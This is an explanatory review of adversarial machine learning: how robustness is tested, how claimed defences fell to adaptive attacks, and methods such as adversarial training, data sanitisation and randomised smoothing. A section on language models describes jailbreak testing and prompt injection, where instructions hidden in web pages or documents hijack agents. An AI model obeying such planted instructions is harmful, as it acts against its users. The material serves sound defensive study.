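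Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain why the problem is hard to avoid for neural networks. A tester can estimate average error from a few hundred or a few thousand random examples, but computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable, and random trials can easily miss it. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the designer would have to show that no attack works.

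Simulations can also err in the other direction, by making changes that no attacker could make. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on data such as loan applications and medical records. In such data, some features, such as a date of birth, can't change, and others depend on one another. If an applicant's total debt is the sum of a mortgage and a credit card balance, an attack that lowers the total must also lower one of its parts. A simulation that ignores these rules may report a weakness that nobody can exploit. The upper bound therefore applies to the attacker the designer has specified, and is informative about real attackers only if that specification is realistic.

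### Defences that failed stronger tests

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers learned how loose these upper bounds could be. Most tests of neural networks used gradient attacks, which follow a gradient to change an image step by step. Such an attack may fail because the network is robust or because the gradient is a poor guide.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers that a leading conference had just accepted. All nine claimed that their methods withstood an attacker with full knowledge, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these methods completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

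A network that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image is a simple case. A tiny change to a pixel usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. Yet the image may be just as close to the decision boundary as before. Athalye and colleagues overcame this by classifying the image with the rounding in place but computing the gradient as if the network did not round. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to find a misclassified image. They attacked defences that make random choices by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

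Their paper lists five warning signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reasons:

- an attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many
- an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with full access
- some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit
- random search finds misclassified images that the gradient attack misses
- a larger limit on the changes does not increase the attack's success

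In each case, the tester has given an attack more power or information without getting a better result. One of the seven defences showed the second sign in its original paper. The network classified 80% of images correctly under an attack with full access, but only 67% when the images came from an attack on a different network.

In the same years, more designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences using only known techniques and reduced the accuracy of each to well below what had been claimed. The table gives three examples from each of the two studies, all for attackers who can change each pixel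 by up to about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the retest | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Coarse encoding of pixel values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
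| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Deleting and reconstructing random pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| A separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Several defences did worse in the retest than adversarial training alone. This is probably because their designers had also used the weak attack to generate training images, so the networks never learned to resist a strong one.

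The adaptive tests failed for various reasons. For the fourth defence in the table, the original test used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps on a network whose output jumps when the image changes even slightly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. In another case, the program that ran the attack left out a standard step.

The failure of the separate detectors is the most instructive, because Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and at first expected the defence to hold. The network assigns an image to the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 3 and 1. An attack that adds 2 to all three scores raises the highest wrong score to 5,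 but the correct class now scores 7 and still wins by 2. The improved attack targets one wrong class at a time and raises its score relative to the others.

Athalye and colleagues covered every paper of a certain kind at one conference, so seven out of nine is a fair measure of how common the problem was there. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate for the whole field. However, they reported on every defence they had initially selected. The designers of all but one replied, and all who replied accepted the result.

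Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what the two remaining papers claimed, both of which used forms of adversarial training. Even those figures were only the lowest accuracies anyone had found so far.

### Standard attacks and public rankings

Carlini and colleagues responded to the failures by advising testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, except for secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. Testers should then try as hard as possible to break the defence. Standard attacks with default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences.

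Many designers lack the time or incentive to do this well, so Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published a common test, AutoAttack, in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as combining four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that the search has finished. Two attacks follow gradients, each with a different measure of success. Another looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients.

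Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on accuracy than any one of them, provided an image counts as safe only if it survives them all. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 8. The measured accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but only two images survive both, so the accuracy under attack is at most 20%.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 published models and, according to Talluri (2026) in *AUTO-ART*, found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test in 2021, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it that way. The maintainers of public rankings also tried to exclude defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those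 that rely on randomness or on steps without a usable gradient (*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, 2025).

A fixed test makes results comparable, but it covers only a particular set of attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from known building blocks. The program attacked 24 defences. For ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more misclassified images than AutoAttack, and for the rest it did about as well or a little better.

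This result somewhat weakens the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AI agents have weakened it further. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark of how well agents break published defences, the best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those in researchers' own code. Models have improved a lot since then, so testers can probably leave more of this work to agents today.

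Errors can also come from the software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same number of computations. For each network, it plotted how accuracy fell under each attack as the permitted change grew, much like the 2014 curves for word changes. It also plotted the lowest curve that all the attacks could achieve together. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches this lowest curve everywhere, and less the further its curve lies above it.

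One of the gradient attacks used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts. A designer who used the second library could easily mistake a weak network for a robust one. The score is also limited because it compares attacks with the best known result, not the true worst case.

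The choice of perturbation set matters at least as much as the choice of attack. Most rankings test one kind of change at a time, such as a bounded change to each pixel. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds and found that accuracy under the worst kind was 23.5 percentage points below the average. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark in which models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most damaging of nine attacks.

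Researchers still repeat old mistakes when they test new kinds of defences. Talluri describes work from 2025 on defences that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to remove an attacker's changes. Earlier tests had computed gradients incorrectly and drawn too few random samples, and the apparent robustness collapsed once researchers fixed both errors. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same pattern for defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training images. Designers had tested these defences with fixed attacks, and after simple adjustments the attacks recovered much more information from most of the defences.

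Two proposals aim to make the standard tests stricter. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes combining attacks that each look for the smallest successful change, so testers do not have to limit the size of the change in advance. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a technique from privacy research, planting special test examples during training. Its audits found systematic weaknesses that standard tests had missed, including in defences with mathematical guarantees.

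### Testing language models

Large language models have made simulated attacks harder to design and to score. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare these attacks with attacks on image classifiers in *Position*, a later version of their paper on why adversarial problems are becoming harder to evaluate. A test on images limits how far each pixel may change, and the gradient shows where to search. But someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot can type anything, and because text consists of separate symbols, there are no small steps for a gradient to guide. When the paper first appeared, people were still better than programs at finding successful attacks.

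The scoring can mislead as well. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence blocks answers with a filter that resembles the judge, it may get a nearly perfect score because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter.

Many tests of AI agents still use a fixed list of attacks. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) found that most work on defending agents did not consider attackers who adapt to the defence. A common threat to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten prompt injection defences on five models, using an attacker that adapts to each defence but sees only the agent's responses. Fixed tests often made the defences look better than they were, and many defences either remained insecure or made the agent much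 less useful. *AutoDojo* also cites a 2026 study in which automated attacks with full knowledge and a lot of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. Automated attacks have evidently caught up a good deal since Rando and colleagues wrote.

For image classifiers, outsiders corrected many of the early claims. Adaptive attacks had broken more than 50 published defences by 2020, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. The paper argues that similar corrections are unlikely for language models, because retesting takes so much computing power that few outsiders have the means or the motive to do it.

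Newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, which some researchers take as a sign of progress. Rando and colleagues reply that this may reflect better behaviour in typical cases, while most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. Others argue that research has moved from artificial problems to real ones, which are inherently harder to measure. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack on a real system is useful even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific progress, though, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, so that researchers can tell whether a new defence is better than the last.

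## Designing classifiers for adversarial use

Biggio and colleagues brought simulated attacks into the design cycle in 2014, mainly revising its evaluation step. They outlined data collection, features and training only briefly and left the work on them to others. Some of that work already existed, but much of it came later.

### Reactive and proactive arms races

In a reactive arms race, spammers study the filter and find a way to disguise their messages. The designer then collects the disguised messages and retrains the filter or adds a feature that detects the disguise, and the spammers start again. In a proactive arms race, the designer simulates attacks to find weaknesses and fixes them before releasing the filter.

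In the one-dimensional spam filter, moving the threshold from 0 to −0.5 in advance catches more disguised spam from the first day of an attack, but the filter also blocks more legitimate mail, even if no attack comes.

### Collecting data

A designer who trains on incoming mail has to decide which messages to leave out, a step called sanitisation. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues proposed judging each message by its effect on the filter. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), needs an inbox that the designer already trusts:

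1. Train a filter on 100 trusted messages and measure its accuracy on 100 others, the quiz set.
2. Add the new message to the training set, retrain, and measure again.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of the two sets, and average the changes in accuracy.
4. Reject the message if accuracy falls much further than it does for ordinary messages. The cut-off was three standard deviations below the median change.

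RONI removed every message of the dictionary attacks, which fill spam with ordinary words. Each of those messages lowered accuracy by more than five standard deviations. Against focused attacks, which aim to block one expected email, RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the email's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. A message built to block one future email barely lowers accuracy on the quiz set, so RONI detects bad data only if it harms the classification of mail the designer already has.

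Sanitisation also has drawbacks when nobody attacks. RONI rejected about 3% of harmless training messages. The filter caught more spam (87% instead of 80%), but the share of legitimate mail delivered fell from 97% to 95%. Training took about a hundred times as long. Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look unlike earlier spam, which would slow the filter's adaptation to it.

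### Choosing features and a model

Classical feature selection is based on how well a feature separates the classes. Biggio and colleagues added a second criterion, how easily an attacker can change the feature. For example, a filter that matches words inexactly still counts "che4p" as "cheap", so the spammer has to mangle the word further and risks losing readers. Biometric systems often measure extra features that indicate whether a face or finger belongs to a living person. Attackers can also target the selection step, since someone who influences the data may steer the designer towards features that are easy to manipulate.

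The choice of model also affects security. A network monitor that counts single bytes can't distinguish normal traffic from an attack with the same byte counts. Anagram, a 2006 detector described by Barreno and colleagues, looked at sequences of typically three to seven bytes, which are harder to imitate. But more detail doesn't always make a detector safer. In the 2014 intrusion experiment, the detector that followed its training data more closely was easier to poison.

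If every feature is open to manipulation, the designer can at least avoid depending on a few of them. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a linear classifier to withstand the deletion of any K features from each input. They started from the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), where s is the score and the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score falls short. The most damaging deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer, so the worst-case loss is

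max(0, 1 − ys + the sum of the K largest values of y wⱼ xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j. Minimising the total of these losses plus a penalty on the weights is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

The two five-word filters from the section on simulated attacks show how spreading weight evenly across words can make a filter harder to evade. A message with all three spam words scores 3.5 with uneven weights and 3.6 with equal ones. If a spammer misspells the two most incriminating words, the score falls to 0.8 with uneven weights and 1.2 with equal ones. The threshold is 1, so only the filter with equal weights still blocks the message.

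Globerson and Roweis trained on only 50 emails at a time and deleted up to 50 terms from each test email. On a public collection, their classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine, even with nothing deleted. On one author's own mail, it was better up to about 20 deletions, after which both classifiers did no better than giving every email the same label. These tests are weaker evidence about performance against spammers than they seem, because the experimenters deleted features at random and tuned K on data with the same number of deletions as the test set. The model also does not account for spammers inserting innocent words, which is one of their easiest tricks. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* covers corrupted as well as missing features, and proves bounds on the risk of a classifier trained by linear programming.

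### Why a penalty on the weights protects a linear classifier

A support vector machine minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of its weights. The usual reason for the penalty is that it prevents overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it also protects against a certain kind of attacker. This attacker can move the training inputs in any direction, but the distances moved, added up over all examples, may not exceed a budget c. For a linear classifier with weights w,

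largest total hinge loss the attacker can cause = ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving an input by a distance d changes its score by at most d‖w‖, so its hinge loss rises by at most d‖w‖. The distances add up to at most c, so the total rises by at most c‖w‖.
2. Suppose no linear classifier gets every training example right. Then whatever the weights, some example is on the wrong side and already has a positive loss. If the attacker spends the whole budget pushing that example further the wrong way, the total rises by exactly c‖w‖.
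3. The two sides are therefore equal for every choice of weights, and whatever minimises one also minimises the other.

For example, let w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖ = 5, and let three examples have ys equal to 2, 0.5 and −1. Their losses are 0, 0.5 and 2, for a total of 2.5. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can raise the third loss from 2 to 3 and the total to 3.5, which is 2.5 + 0.2 × 5. Using the budget on the first example would leave its loss at 0, because ys would fall only to 1.

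The equality holds only for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, when all examples share one budget and no linear classifier separates the training data. If the data are separable, c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on the damage. Some popular nonlinear support vector machines can separate any training set after transforming the inputs, so for them c‖w‖ is always just an upper limit. The standard support vector machine penalises ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but this gives the same classifiers for a suitable choice of c.

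The shared budget is the condition that matters most for security. A spammer's changes don't draw on one budget shared across messages, since the spammer can disguise every message. If the attacker in the example could move all three inputs by 0.2 each, the total loss would be 4.5. Xu and colleagues considered such per-example attackers too pessimistic for noise, and they were probably right, but the per-example version is the appropriate one for evasion. The theorem also only partly supports the idea, put forward by Barreno and colleagues in 2006, that penalising complicated classifiers helps against poisoning, because the theorem's attacker can move inputs but can't change labels or add examples.

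The theorem gives the designer a principled way to choose the penalty, because each way of measuring the attacker's changes to the features leads to a different norm of the weights. For example, the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.5 can change the score by 1 under the first set of weights and by 2 under the second. An attacker who can shift only one feature, by 1, can change it by 2 under the first set and by 1 under the second. The designer should therefore penalise the sum of the absolute weights against the first attacker, which favours relying on few features, and the largest absolute weight against the second, which favours relying on many.

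### Adversarial training

For a neural network nobody has such a formula, so designers approximate the worst case by attacking the network while it learns. Adversarial training looks for weights w that minimise

the average over training examples of: max over x′ in N(x) of loss(w; x′, y)

where N(x) is again the set of inputs the attacker can make from x. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

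1. Start from the original image or a random point near it.
2. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit. Repeat this several times.
3. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

With ten repetitions, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. A single large step takes much less, but networks trained that way can suddenly lose all resistance to multi-step attacks, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the strongest fast configuration the researchers knew of avoided this failure in only half of its training runs. When they added a safeguard, all four runs avoided it, with 50.45% of CIFAR-10 test images still classified correctly under attack. A multi-step method that used more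 computation did better.

Another problem is that the attack in step 2 maximises the loss, while a real attacker wants a wrong answer. With more than two classes, the altered image with the highest loss may be one the network still classifies correctly. Suppose the network assigns one altered image a probability of 35% for the correct class and 32.5% for each of two others. It assigns another 45% for the correct class and 50% for a wrong one. The usual loss, −ln of the correct class's probability, is 1.05 for the first image and 0.80 for the second. The program therefore trains on the first image, even though only the second is misclassified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) argues for treating adversarial training as a game in which the two sides optimise different quantities.

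### A guarantee for each input

Adversarial training doesn't show whether a better attack exists. Randomised smoothing guarantees that no attack can alter the classifier's answer by changing the input up to a certain size. The designer makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, has the network classify the copies, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in 2019.

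With two classes, let p be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label.

1. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r and keeps its shape.
2. The network gives the winning label on some region that contains a share p of the original cloud. Of all such regions, the one that loses most from the move is everything on one side of a flat surface at right angles to it. That surface lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.
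3. After the move, the surface is Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ standard deviations from the centre. The winning label keeps its majority as long as this is positive.

No change smaller than the certified radius can therefore alter the answer:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With more than two classes, R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the share of copies assigned to the most common class and p_B is the share assigned to the second most common. With two classes, if σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

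The proof uses no property of the network and holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system, but the method has practical weaknesses. The designer has to estimate p from a sample. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample agree, the designer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p exceeds 99.3%, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. The radius also measures straight-line distance, whereas the usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to 0.031. Those changes can add up to a distance of about 1.7, and with σ = 0.5, a certificate for that distance requires more than 99.9% of the copies to agree. Increasing σ extends the radius for a given p, but the added noise obscures the picture. Finally, the certificate guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images with a correct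 answer and a large enough radius.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The public ranking RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network under attack. The table gives its entries as of April 2026 for attackers who can change each pixel by up to 0.031. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes instead of ten.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
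| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |
| CIFAR-10, highest-ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| CIFAR-10, verifiable network of 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| CIFAR-100, highest-ranked | 75.22% | 42.66% | – |

The rise from 44% to 74% is real progress. Much of it came with larger networks and more data, as the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. The leading CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the original training set has 50,000. The network still fails on more than a quarter of the test images, under changes that people barely notice. It dates from 2024, so the top result had not changed for about two years. The runner-up scored 75.28% on the standard test, enough for first place, but a tailored attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

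The leader's accuracy on unaltered images is only about one percentage point below that of the ordinary network in the table. This understates the loss, because the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, and finds that adversarial training still reduces accuracy substantially. However, its CIFAR-10 networks reach at most 64% accuracy under attack, so it may not show how much accuracy the best current models lose.

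The verifiable network is the only one in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table with a proven accuracy under attack, and that figure is six years old, so it is a poor guide to what certified methods can do now. But the proof gives a lower bound, so we know the network's true accuracy under attack is between the proven 32.24% and the measured 32.64%. The top-ranked network has no proven lower bound, so its true accuracy under attack could be anywhere below the measured 73.71%.

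### Randomness, secrecy and updating

Randomised smoothing doesn't depend on secrecy, but other uses of randomness are meant to make the classifier harder to predict, for example by blurring the decision boundary or by checking randomly chosen parts of a network packet, as Anagram did. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues expected randomised answers to be useful in only a few situations, since they raise the error on ordinary data and an attacker can still recover the same information with more work. If a filter blocks each copy of a message with probability 90%, a spammer who sends 22 copies has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers have since broken several such defences by averaging over the random choices. RobustBench discourages entries that rely on randomness unless they come with a proof.

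Secrecy has the same limits. An email provider can stop sending error messages to spammers and block the remote images that reveal when someone has opened a message, but it can't block every source of feedback. The 2006 paper suggested deceiving attackers by making one intrusion appear to be permitted and watching who tries it. It also pointed out a trade-off between secrecy and data. A filter trained by a single user is harder to copy but learns from less mail than a filter everybody uses, which attackers can copy and test their messages on.

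The reactive arms race continues after release, and theory offers a guarantee for this stage that classical design lacked. Suppose a provider runs M different filters, follows one of them at random for each email, and shifts the odds towards those that have made fewer mistakes. By a standard result on prediction with expert advice, the expected number of mistakes over K emails exceeds that of the best single filter by at most about √(K ln M / 2). For ten filters and 10,000 emails, that is at most about 107 extra mistakes, or 1% of the emails. The bound holds even if the distribution of emails changes over time and the attacker chooses each email after studying all the earlier ones. But the provider must find out the true label of every email, and if all ten filters are bad, the combination may be bad too. Barreno and colleagues suggested adding a new filter whenever an attack succeeds, which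 makes the reactive designer's usual response part of a procedure with a known bound on extra mistakes.

### Does the field reward attacks over defences?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, blames incentives for the shortage of usable defences. Among the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, Zhang counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers 2.1 to 1 at security conferences, while the numbers were closer to equal at AI conferences.

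Attack papers and defence papers arguably face different standards. An attack has to work only once, perhaps under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold against every attacker who adapts to it, and it can't make the system slow or inaccurate. Defences often need engineering that universities can't do, and companies that have working defences seldom publish them.

The count is weaker evidence than the argument because it depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review, on attacks without access to the model, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Without it, the totals before removing duplicates are 615 attack papers and 558 defence papers. Leaving out the review of certified robustness instead, which cites 19 and 162, gives 768 and 401. Still, 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers. The count also depends on how papers are labelled.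 A paper that breaks a published defence would normally count as attack research, but designers learned from such papers which defences to trust.

Zhang answers two objections. The first is that a young field has to map the threats before it can defend against them. Zhang accepts this for some areas but replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples for years, and that the gap widened as the field grew. The second is that the bottleneck is turning existing defences into working products. Zhang largely concedes this and extends the proposal to cover engineering and deployment, but maintains that defences kept inside companies don't add to shared knowledge. The paper does not say which incentives would help.

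### Which steps have theory behind them

Training is now the part of the design process with the strongest theoretical support. A designer can calculate the worst case exactly for a linear classifier, and the theorems of 2026 show that robust learning by vote needs about as much data as ordinary learning in the worst case. Adversarial training of neural networks takes its objective from that theory, but the evidence for its reliability is empirical. Evaluation can rely on a proof where a certificate exists, and otherwise depends on how hard someone has tried to break the system. In data collection, voting certificates give a guarantee against a stated number of planted examples, while RONI's cut-off of three standard deviations is a rule of thumb.

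Designers choose features almost entirely by judgement. They have no theorem for working out which words a spammer can change without losing customers, and a mistake about this undermines the later steps, which assume that the set of possible manipulations is correct.
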